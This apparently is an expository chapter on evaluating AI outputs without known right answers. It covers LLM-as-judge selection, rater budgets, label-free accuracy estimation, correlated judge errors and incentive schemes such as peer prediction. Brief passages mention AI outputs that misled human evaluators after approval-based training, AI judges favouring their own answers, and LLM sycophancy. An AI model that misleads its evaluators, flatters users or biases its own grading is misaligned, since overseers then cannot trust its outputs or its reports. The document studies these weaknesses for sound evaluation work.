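Suppose raters must label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and 40% choose "toxic" while 60% choose "not toxic". If everyone thinks only their own answer is reasonable, 40% accept "toxic". If half of those who chose "not toxic" would have accepted either answer, 70% accept "toxic". A website that removes comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the raters chose the same labels in both.

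### Choosing an AI judge by forced choice

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests how much this matters when an organisation picks an AI judge. It compares nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, covering relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, among others. The models answered both by forced choice and by marking every acceptable answer.

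They then chose the judge that scored best on each of several measures of agreement with people, and checked how well it would do two jobs. The first was to filter content by allowing and blocking the same items as people would, and the second was to estimate how common some property was among a system's outputs. Judges chosen using forced-choice answers did as much as 31% worse than judges chosen using every acceptable answer.

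An earlier version compared eight judges on toxic comments. When only one answer could be chosen, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. When the researchers allowed for several acceptable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

The models differed a great deal in how they handled items for which they accepted more than one answer. When rating how fluent a summary was, a model that had chosen the negative answer would also accept the positive one with a probability between 0.1 and 0.53, depending on the model. If people and a model accept the same two answers but pick different ones when forced to choose, the comparison counts this as an error by the model.

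The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers had only forced-choice ratings from people, so they assumed a range of rates at which people would accept a second answer, based on how the AI models behaved. The 31% is therefore the largest loss under those assumptions, and the loss could be smaller if people seldom accept a second answer. When the assumed rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well. That measure compares whole distributions and heavily penalises a judge that gives almost no probability to an answer people often choose.

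The remedy need not take much extra work. A "maybe" option works on yes-or-no items if raters are told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. For existing data, the researchers found that collecting both kinds of rating on just 100 items let them choose a judge almost as well as collecting them on all items.

Neither remedy would help much with the two doctors who have different standards. If each is sure that the other is wrong, each will mark only one answer, and the fuller ratings will add no information beyond what forced choice had already collected.

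### More items or more raters

All these methods need several ratings per item, and on a fixed budget, collecting more of them means testing fewer items. With 1,000 ratings, testers could have one person rate each of 1,000 items, five people rate each of 200, or twenty people rate each of 50. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, examines how best to divide such a budget.

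The researchers simulated comparisons between two systems. Each item had its own probabilities for the possible answers. The human ratings and system A's answers came from these probabilities, while system B's answers came from a distorted version, so A was always better. The researchers then checked whether the test could detect A's advantage at the usual level of statistical significance. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and based the probabilities on five real sets of ratings covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs.

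On every dataset, at least one scoring method gave reliable results with 1,000 ratings or fewer. The reliable design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item, but testers often use three to five. Pandita and colleagues say this practice comes from research on labelling data to train models rather than to compare them.

Five raters give a poor estimate of how opinion divides. If 70% of people would call an item "toxic", the share among five raters will be off by an average of 17 percentage points. With twenty raters, the average error falls to about 8 points. When testers score systems by how closely they match the distribution of ratings, errors this large can hide a real difference between systems.

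The best way to split a rating budget between items and raters depends on the scoring method. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that when testers only want to know whether a system matches the majority, adding items helps more than adding raters. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* summarises the result as a need for at least ten raters, which is too general because it overlooks this case. It also reports that total variation, which uses the whole distribution of ratings, needed the smallest total budget.

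Extra items make it easier to tell which system matches the majority better, but they don't undo the effect of small panels on the scores. On items with a 70–30 split, a panel of three will choose the minority answer 22% of the time. These minority answers act like the wrong labels in the formula at the start and shrink the gap between two systems by about 43%, however many items there are.

The simulation probably underestimates how many ratings an evaluation needs. It treats every rating as if it came from a new person, but real raters usually judge many items and bring the same habits to each, so 1,000 ratings from 20 people give less information than 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people. The simulation also added another answer from each system whenever it added a rater, so some of the benefit of ten or more raters may have come from having more answers to rate.

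### Whether disagreement is information

The case for more raters depends on whether their disagreement is worth recording. In the 2010s the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that it is, because disagreement contains information that is lost when only a single label is kept. Korn and Welty take the same position today. They criticise the field's "single truth" paradigm, in which every input has one right label, and think it fails on subjects such as ethics and harmful intent.

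Some of the spread in ratings is still noise, such as careless ratings that don't reflect a point of view. In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) argue that developers must take disagreement into account, but note that people sometimes disagree with themselves over time.

The opposing view is that some questions have one right answer, and a spread of opinion is no substitute for it. Even if only three radiologists in ten see a tumour on a scan, the patient still either has one or doesn't. A system that reports a tumour on 30% of its runs would match the panel perfectly without helping the patient. Elangovan and colleagues (2024) similarly expect people to vary more when judging how readable a text is, where variation can be "a feature rather than a bug", than when judging whether one sentence follows from another.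 This distinction is hard to apply in practice, since all five people agreed on only 58% of the items in the paper's example of the second kind of task.

Korn and Welty concede part of this when they write that a single ground truth may exist even where nobody can measure it. Testers can resolve much of the dispute by identifying which of the four situations they are in.

When nobody knows the answer, the view that there is one right answer is correct. If seven in ten mathematicians expect a conjecture to be true, it is still either true or false. Their split is a fair measure of the field's confidence, but scoring a system against it would reward the system for repeating the field's opinion and penalise it for correctly disagreeing. It is better to leave the item unscored until someone finds a proof or a counterexample.

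The one-answer view also fits questions that are merely impractical to check. For these, disagreement helps evaluators decide what to check first. In the DeepFact study, for example, most of the experts' mistakes on planted claims were among those the AI verifier disputed.

Aroyo and Welty's view fits cases where experts hold different standards. No hidden fact would settle whether a chatbot's reply needs a disclaimer, so the majority's answer shows only what the majority prefers. Testers should keep the distribution of answers and record which experts tend to agree with each other. They can then report that a system meets one group's standard and fails another's, which is more useful to a hospital than a single score.

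Their view also fits unclear questions, at least at first. Raters disagreed about "Cheesehead" because they read the question in two ways. Testers can let raters mark every acceptable answer, or rewrite the question separately for American and Dutch readers. Each rewritten question may then have one right answer and need only one label.

Neither view helps when every rater makes the same mistake, because the majority vote, the average and the whole distribution will all contain it.

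## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Comparing evaluators' answers can expose a mistake only if some of them didn't make it, because only then do they disagree. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used such disagreements to estimate how accurate evaluators are without knowing any of the right answers. The estimates can be very good, but they depend on assumptions about which mistakes the evaluators share, and those assumptions often don't hold for AI judges.

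### What disagreement proves

Suppose two evaluators give different answers to 30% of a set of yes-or-no items. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their error rates add up to at least 30%. The total is higher if they are both wrong on some items where they agree. Their average accuracy is therefore at most 85%, and at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more of the items.

Full agreement proves nothing about accuracy, since two evaluators who agree on every item may be wrong about all of them.

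*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out more generally which results are logically possible given the answers. For example, an evaluator might judge ten statements and call four "true" and six "false". A result consists of three numbers, which are how many statements are really true, how many of those the evaluator got right, and how many of the false ones it got right. Ten statements allow 286 possible results. Given the evaluator's answers, only 35 remain, because the number of correct "true" answers can be anything from zero to four (five possibilities) and the number of correct "false" answers anything from zero to six (seven possibilities). The 35 still include a perfect score and a score of zero.

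With a second evaluator, testers can set an alarm that goes off when both evaluators can't meet some standard at once. In one example, the AI model GPT-4 and the creators of a benchmark called MT-Bench each compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies. The creators preferred the first reply 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3.

The two graders can't both have been more than two thirds right on each of the three kinds of pair. GPT-4 called only 3 ties, so for it to be more than two thirds right on ties, there could be at most 4 real ones. By the same reasoning, the first reply could be better in at most 5 pairs and the second in at most 14. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 pairs. Corrada-Emmanuel puts the limit lower, at 46%, but the totals don't support that figure. If the first reply was better in 6 pairs and the second in 15, with 4 ties, both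 graders could have been at least two thirds right on every kind.

Such an alarm can't show which grader failed, or even that a right answer exists. MT-Bench's human experts agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Two of them therefore average at most about 90% accuracy, but only if each pair of replies has one correct verdict.

### Three evaluators

To estimate accuracy rather than only set limits on it, testers need a third evaluator and two assumptions. The first is that the evaluators are conditionally independent, meaning they make the same mistakes no more often than chance would produce. The second is that each evaluator is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no.

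Suppose evaluator A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items. The same calculation gives 66% for A and C, and 62% for B and C. Testers see only these three agreement rates and have to infer each evaluator's accuracy from them.

Let $b$ be twice an evaluator's accuracy minus 1, so that it is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Let $c$ be twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1. Under the two assumptions, each pair's $c$ is the product of its members' $b$ values, so $c_{AB} = b_A b_B$. Multiplying $c_{AB}$ by $c_{AC}$ and dividing by $c_{BC}$ cancels out B and C:

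$$b_A = \sqrt{\frac{c_{AB}\, c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

A $b$ of 0.8 means an accuracy of 90%, which is correct. The same calculation, which doesn't require looking up any answers, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

The three agreement rates also have a second solution. Evaluators with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same rates, because every $b$ changes sign and the products stay the same. Testers have to rule this out by assuming that most of the evaluators do better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable, but people judging persuasive AI outputs can do worse than chance, as they did in part of Wen and colleagues' experiment. Under this assumption, three independent evaluators who were each wrong 60% of the time would appear to be 60% accurate.

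### When two evaluators share mistakes

Now suppose that A and B are still right 90% and 80% of the time but are both wrong on 7.5% of items, rather than the 2% expected if their mistakes were independent. They then agree on 85% of items instead of 74%, while their agreement with C stays the same. The formula now gives accuracies of about 98% for A, 86% for B and 67% for C. The shared mistakes raise the estimates for A and B and lower the estimate for C.

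Anyone who uses these figures to combine the evaluators' answers will be overconfident. When A and B agree and C disagrees, the estimated accuracies imply that A and B are right more than 99% of the time, but they are right on only 82% of those items.

Testers can detect the overlap if it is large enough. If A and B agreed on more than 87.5% of items, the formula would put A's accuracy above 100%, so testers would know that an assumption had failed. A smaller overlap produces believable estimates, so testers get no warning.

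AI judges are likely to share mistakes because developers train them on much the same text and in similar ways. Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models overlapped in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models came from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main test, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority answer from 100 people.

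If $k$ judges' mistakes have an average correlation of $\varphi$, their votes are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/\varphi$, or about 2.6.

| Task | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge | Majority vote expected from independent judges |
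|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (main set) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question, other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two AI replies is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main set, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

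Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their mistakes less correlated. The mistakes of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of the overlap could arise because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli grouped the items by how much people had disagreed about them and found that difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 14% with finer groups. But the items people disagree about may not be the ones that are difficult for AI models, so the true share could be larger.

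When the 100 people were split on an item, their majority may also be a poor standard, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable answers. But this can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on the AI replies, where each item had a fixed right answer. Kohli acknowledges that newer models' mistakes may overlap less.

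### Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists

The calculation for A, B and C also assumed that an evaluator is equally accurate on both kinds of item, but real evaluators often aren't. When five dentists looked for decay on X-rays, four were better at recognising healthy teeth than decayed ones, while the fifth was better at recognising decay.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped that assumption and allowed for more than two possible answers. In their data, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale, using a standard form filled in for each patient. One of the five rated every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings. Nobody knew the correct rating for any patient. The method works in four steps.

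1. Make a first guess at each patient's true category from the ratings. A patient with five ratings of 2 and two ratings of 1 counts as five sevenths in category 2 and two sevenths in category 1.
2. Treat these guesses as correct. Work out how common each category is and, for each anaesthetist, how often patients who are truly in one category receive each of the four ratings.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each patient belongs to each category.
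4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a patient is truly in category $k$ is proportional to

$$\pi_k \times \prod_j \theta_j(y_j \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the estimated share of patients in category $k$, and $\theta_j(y_j \mid k)$ is the estimated chance that anaesthetist $j$ gives the rating $y_j$ to a patient who belongs there. An anaesthetist who seldom gives a 3 to patients in other categories will therefore move the result a long way by giving one. Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the anaesthetists are conditionally independent.

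Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version of the model to the same ratings. They estimated that about 38% of patients were in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. When a patient was truly in category 1, the anaesthetist who rated every form three times gave a 1 an estimated 86% of the time and a 2 about 10% of the time. The model left almost no doubt about which category 40 of the 45 patients were in. One of the other five had a 60% chance of being in category 2 and a 40% chance of being in category 1.

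Dawid and Skene's own procedure tends to give even more certain estimates. If an anaesthetist never makes a particular mistake among 45 patients, the procedure may estimate the chance of that mistake as exactly zero. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right more often than not but can make any mistake.

Neither version of the model can show whether the near-certainty about 40 patients is justified. All five anaesthetists read the same forms. If a form left out a heart condition, they would probably all rate the patient as too healthy, and the model would count their agreement as evidence that the rating was correct. It also counts one anaesthetist's three ratings of the same form as independent evidence, although someone who misreads a form once may well misread it the same way a few weeks later.

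When Kohli applied the method to the nine AI judges, it was right on 70.7% of the main set, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on the plausible explanations (89.5% against 88.7%) and made almost no difference on the other two tasks. These results are expected when judges share mistakes, because the first step treats the majority's mistakes as correct, the second gives high scores to the judges that made them, and the third gives those judges more weight.

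Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy on items with known answers barely helped either, gaining at most 0.2 points over a simple majority. Testers who had known answers would usually have done better to find the most accurate judge and use only that judge's verdicts.

### Spectral methods

Dawid and Skene's procedure can also settle on a wrong solution if it starts from a bad guess. *Spectral methods* avoid this by extending the calculation for A, B and C to any number of evaluators. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, code each yes as 1 and each no as −1, then measure how strongly each pair's answers vary together. If the evaluators are conditionally independent, the covariance of evaluators $i$ and $j$ is

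$$r_{ij} = (1 - m^2)\, b_i\, b_j$$

where $m$ is the share of items whose true answer is yes minus the share whose true answer is no. Each $b$ now comes from an evaluator's average accuracy on the two kinds of item, so the two accuracies no longer have to be equal.

Ten evaluators form 45 pairs, and the method looks for ten numbers, one per evaluator, whose pairwise products best match the 45 covariances. It then uses groups of three evaluators to find $m$, which lets it calculate each evaluator's accuracy on each kind of item. Testers still have to assume that most evaluators do better than chance. Using four times as many items roughly halves the error from chance variation, but adding items does not remove the error from mistakes that evaluators share.

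Label-free estimates have done well in some comparisons with expert labels. In *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, Jung and Lease (2012) estimated the performance of ten programs, each entered in a contest by a different team, using only the programs' answers. For three of four measures, the estimates correlated highly with scores based on expert judgements. A high correlation shows that the estimates can roughly rank the programs, but not that the estimated scores are accurate, since the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were ten points too high.

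### Counting unknowns

A quick way to check whether a set of answers could contain enough information to estimate accuracy is to compare the number of unknown quantities with the number of separate facts in the data, as Walter and Irwig (1988) do in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*.

Two evaluators who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. The shares of the four add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. But there are five unknowns: each evaluator's error rate on yes items, each one's error rate on no items, and the share of items whose true answer is yes.

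| Design | Unknowns | Separate facts |
|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators, one set of items | 5 | 3 |
| Three evaluators, one set | 7 | 7 |
| Four evaluators, one set | 9 | 15 |
| Two evaluators, two sets | 6 | 6 |

With three evaluators, there can be just enough data to estimate their error rates and how common the condition is, but none left over to test the assumptions. In an example from Walter and Irwig, three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked with asbestos, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. An estimated 5.4% of the men had it, and readers 1, 2 and 3 missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. Walter and Irwig point out that reader 2 may look the least accurate only because readers 1 and 3 shared mistakes. Even if the readers' mistakes were independent, the miss rates would be very imprecise, because only about 90 men had the condition on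 these estimates. The standard error on reader 2's 36% is 17 percentage points.

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if both are given to two groups of people. Their example was a pair of skin tests for tuberculosis. The results provide three independent proportions per group, which is enough to estimate the six unknowns, namely the two error rates of each test and the infection rate in each group. The method works only if the groups have different infection rates, each test is equally accurate in both groups, and the tests are conditionally independent. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the method generally makes both look more accurate than they are, and the estimated infection rates can be wrong in either direction.

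Testers could apply this design by having two AI judges check the outputs of an older and a newer system. The systems probably get different shares of answers right, as the method requires. But the judges' error rates may also change, as people's did when Wen and colleagues trained a model on approval. If the judges accepted more wrong answers from the newer system, testers would mistake some of the extra acceptances for improvement.

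Four or more evaluators provide more data than is needed to estimate their accuracy, and testers can use the extra data to check whether the assumption of independence fits. Walter and Irwig warn that this check may miss real dependence. The data can also fail the check for other reasons, such as evaluators improving with practice.

### Different answers that fit the same data

Evaluators A, B and C show how much the conclusion depends on whether testers allow for shared mistakes. A and B agree on 85% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If the right answer is yes for half the items, each evaluator makes mistakes equally often on yes and no items, and C's mistakes are independent of the others', then every row of the table predicts exactly the same pattern of answers, including how often each evaluator disagrees with the other two.

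| A's accuracy | B's accuracy | C's accuracy | Items on which A and B are both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 86% | 67% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 7.5% |
| 70% | 65% | 90% | 25% |

C is the worst evaluator in the top row and the best in the bottom row. Collecting more answers would not help to choose between the rows, because all three would still fit perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when unlimited data of the same kind could not determine it.

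Medical statisticians have criticized attempts to estimate test accuracy without a definitive diagnosis. In 2004 Albert and Dodd warned that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same test results about equally well yet give different estimates of the tests' accuracy. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model's accuracy estimates are right. Pepe and Janes raised similar doubts in 2007.

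The usual replies are to model the dependence, to check a few answers, or to report how much the result changes with the assumptions.

*Modelling the dependence* takes more evaluators. Four evaluators form six pairs. Letting each pair share mistakes at one rate on yes items and another on no items adds 12 unknowns to the original nine, for a total of 21, but there are only 15 facts. Nine judges supply 511 facts, which is enough for such a model, but it still couldn't detect a mistake that all nine share. Kohli cites CARE, a method that allows for correlations between AI judges and reduced the error of the combined verdict by up to 25%, but doubts that any such method can make up for the missing independence. Testers also can't assume that judges share mistakes mainly with others from the same company, since each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel combined judges from different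 companies.

*Checking a few answers* is much more powerful when someone can do it, especially if testers choose the right items. A and B agree but C disagrees on 28.5% of items. On those items, A and B are right more than 99% of the time in the top row of the table, 82% in the middle row and 21% in the bottom row. If an expert worked out the true answers to 20 of them, A and B should be right on about 20, 16 or 4, depending on the row. If no expert can settle real items, testers can use planted ones, but they must then assume that the evaluators share mistakes on planted items about as often as on real ones.

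*Sensitivity analysis* means repeating the estimate under different assumptions and reporting the range. For A, the reported accuracy would be between 70% and 98%. A range is less satisfying than a single figure, but readers can see from it how little the answers alone reveal about A's accuracy.

Paying evaluators through scoring rules that reward truthful reports addresses a different problem, since honest evaluators can share mistakes too.

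### Ranking systems with AI judges

Testers often want to know only which of several systems is best, and they may not need to know the judge's accuracy to find out. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* for a judge that marks each answer right or wrong, is equally accurate on every system, and doesn't pass wrong answers more often than right ones.

Suppose an AI judge passes 60% of system X's answers and 50% of system Y's. If the judge is perfect, X is right 60% of the time and Y 50%. If the judge passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, X is right about 36% of the time and Y about 18%. X is better in both cases, but the pass rates alone don't show by how much.

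With three or more grades, even the ranking can be uncertain. Suppose the judge grades answers as poor, fair or good, worth 1, 2 and 3 points.

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average if the judge is perfect | Average if the judge calls 60% of poor answers fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| System Y | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 | 1.85 |

System X wins if the judge is perfect, but system Y wins if the judge is too kind to poor answers, because more of X's "fair" answers are then actually poor relative to its score. Vossler and colleagues prove that the winner can depend on such assumptions even with any number of judges and unlimited data, unless testers know more about how the judges make mistakes. A large gap between two systems may hold under every plausible assumption about those mistakes, but a small one may not.

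Vossler and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the judges as probabilities and then varying them. This gave more accurate rankings on several benchmarks, and the stated ranges contained the correct value more often, by 30% in some cases. Their assumption that a judge is equally accurate on every system still needs care, because AI judges can favour their own answers. They address the most obvious cases by not letting a model judge others from its own family.

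*AGORA* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to the AI judges on a panel that it estimates to be reliable. On 100 randomly assembled panels across three benchmarks, its scores matched human ratings more closely than the standard methods' scores did. Dawid and Skene's method needed several times as many items to be equally accurate. But AGORA's method learns only from the judges' own scores, so it keeps any bias that all of them share.

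Measures of how much to trust a single verdict have the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) examines several, including one based on how evenly a panel's votes split. That measure gives a unanimous panel a perfect score for certainty, whether the panel is right or wrong.

Agreement can still help researchers decide which AI judges are worth an expert's time. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used it to screen judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They wanted a judge that could run on local computers, so they looked for local models whose scores matched those of two commercial models about as closely as the commercial models' scores matched each other. Two of the three local judges passed on six of seven qualities. DeShong and colleagues say this doesn't show that the judges are accurate, and no dental hygiene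 expert has graded the answers yet.

Their checks also found that one commercial judge had flagged the coach for inventing facts when none of the other four judges had. The researchers list this among the problems that the raw scores had hidden. The flags may well be false alarms, but they could also mark real errors that the other judges missed, so an expert should probably look at those answers first.

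## Scoring evaluators by what their answers reveal about others

An evaluator that notices a mistake the others missed, as that commercial judge may have done, is useful only if it reports the mistake. Human evaluators may not look carefully, or may keep quiet when they expect the others to disagree. A bonus for correct verdicts would help with both problems, but nobody can pay one if the right verdict is never known.

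When there is no known answer to score evaluators against, paying them for agreeing with each other fails because it can reward them for hiding faults. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain the problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with an example about product ratings, but the same numbers work for reviewers of AI-written proofs. Suppose half the proofs are sound, and each reviewer, working alone, finds a sound proof convincing 85% of the time and a flawed one 45% of the time. When a reviewer spots a fault, there is still a 54% chance that the next reviewer will find the proof convincing, because the fault may be imaginary and people often miss real ones. If she is paid only for agreeing, she can therefore expect to earn more by passing the proof than by reporting the fault.

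### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' alternative, *peer prediction*, also compares two reviewers' reports, but pays the first reviewer for how well her report predicts the second.

1. The first reviewer reports "sound" or "flawed".
2. The organiser uses her report, and the rates above, to forecast what a second reviewer will report.
3. The second reviewer reports.
4. The first reviewer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual report.

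| First reviewer reports | Forecast that the second reports "sound" | Score if the second reports "sound" | Score if the second reports "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Flawed" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 |

Scores closer to zero are better, and the organiser can add a fixed sum so that nobody ends up owing money. A reviewer who found a fault believes there is a 54% chance that the second reviewer will report "sound". If she reports the fault, her expected score is

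$$0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

If she hides it, her expected score is

$$0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$$

The logarithm is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that people expect their best score from a forecast that matches their own beliefs. An honest answer produces that forecast, so the reviewer expects to score best by being honest. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but she has to trust the organiser to do it and the second reviewer to be honest.

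In this example, effort raises a reviewer's expected score only slightly, from −0.66 for approving every proof unread to −0.63 for reading carefully and reporting honestly. If reading a proof takes $100 worth of work, the organiser would have to pay more than $4,000 per point to make reading worthwhile. At that rate, one colleague's verdict could change a careful reviewer's pay by more than $3,500. Averaging her scores against several colleagues would reduce the role of luck but not eliminate it.

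### How honest reporting can break down

The organiser's forecasts also have to match the reviewer's beliefs. If a reviewer thinks 90% of the proofs are sound but the organiser assumes half are, she expects a colleague to pass a proof with 73% probability even after she finds a fault in it. That is much closer to the forecast for "sound" (71%) than for "flawed" (54%), so she can expect a better score if she hides the fault. Miller and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for such beliefs before they see the item. They concede that the method can't fully handle "yes-men", who know something about the next person's taste as well as about the item.

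Even reviewers who agree with the forecasts may not report honestly. If everyone else always reports "sound", each reviewer does best by doing the same. They all score −0.34, which is better than the −0.63 for careful work, without reading a proof. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, because no one can gain by changing their behaviour alone. The organiser can fix the total payout, so that one reviewer's gain is another's loss. The group then can't earn more by colluding, but its members can still avoid reading the proofs.

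Later methods subtract how predictable the second report was without the first. The average result is the *mutual information* between the two reports, which measures how much knowing one improves a forecast of the other. Reviewers who always report "sound" get zero, because their reports were already completely predictable. But the subtraction doesn't stop reviewers from relying on an easy cue they can all see, such as a proof's length. The table assumes that half the proofs are long and that length is unrelated to soundness.

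| What every reviewer does | Average peer-prediction score | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the proof and reports honestly | −0.63 | 0.015 |
| Always reports "sound" | −0.34 | 0 |
| Reports "sound" if the proof is long | −0.56 | 0.69 |

Reviewers scored by mutual information get a score more than 40 times as high for judging proofs by length as for reading them carefully. They don't have to coordinate, because a shared habit of trusting long proofs would have the same effect.

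### Bayesian truth serum

For peer prediction, the organiser has to know how often reviewers pass sound and flawed proofs. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method that doesn't require this, called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

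Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is this person's prediction of that share, and $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part penalises inaccurate predictions, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. In the proof example, a reviewer who found a fault expects 46% of the others to report "flawed", while one who found none expects only 29%. So the first reviewer thinks the group's average prediction for "flawed" is too low. In a very large group of honest reviewers, her expected score from the first part of the formula is 0.15 if she reports the fault and −0.19 if she hides it.

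The people must still share the same background beliefs, but the organiser no longer has to know what those beliefs are. The group also has to be large enough that no one person's answer noticeably shifts the averages.

If $\alpha$ is 1, the scores add up to zero, so the group can't raise its total by all giving the same uninformative answer. A smaller $\alpha$ removes this protection. If everyone answers "yes" but predicts that only 80% will, each person gains 0.22 from the first part of the score and loses $\alpha$ times 0.22 in the second. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum to train language models not to just tell users what they want to hear. It describes a group whose answers converged on one option before its predictions did, so the group received high scores instead of zero.

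### The surprisingly popular answer

People's predictions of how others will answer can also help to find the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes, but the group's average prediction is that 75% will. "Yes" wins the vote, but "no" is the *surprisingly popular* answer because it gets 40% against a predicted 25%. "No" is also correct, since the capital is Harrisburg.

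Suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. People who don't know whether it is the capital will predict that between 60% and 90% of people say "yes". The actual share is 60%, below the average prediction, which suggests that the answer is "no".

Prelec and colleagues use two idealised questions to show that asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them for predictions. One is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

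| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, because those figures are identical.

The researchers tested the rule on 490 items. They asked three groups of about 30 to 50 people about the 50 state capitals, and 39 online workers about 80 pieces of trivia. They had 25 dermatologists judge 80 skin lesions, and 20 art professionals and 20 students estimate the prices of 90 artworks. Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the items where they had also recorded confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

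The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia. Every question about capitals named the state's largest city, so many of them invited the kind of mistake the rule corrects. On most of the trivia, people predicted a nearly even split, which left the rule little room to overturn the majority.

The artworks are closer to the problem of reviewing AI outputs. Everyone knew that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so most people guessed low when unsure. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was expensive, but a majority vote of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about 25% of the votes were enough to call a work expensive. If reviewers similarly assume that most polished reports are sound, a minority who find a serious fault could be right but outvoted.

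### Honest answers can be wrong

None of these methods can supply evidence that the evaluators lack. The twelve teaching experts who accepted the error about DNA replication weren't hiding anything, so paying them for honesty would have changed nothing. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be false. They suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence" instead of what is true.

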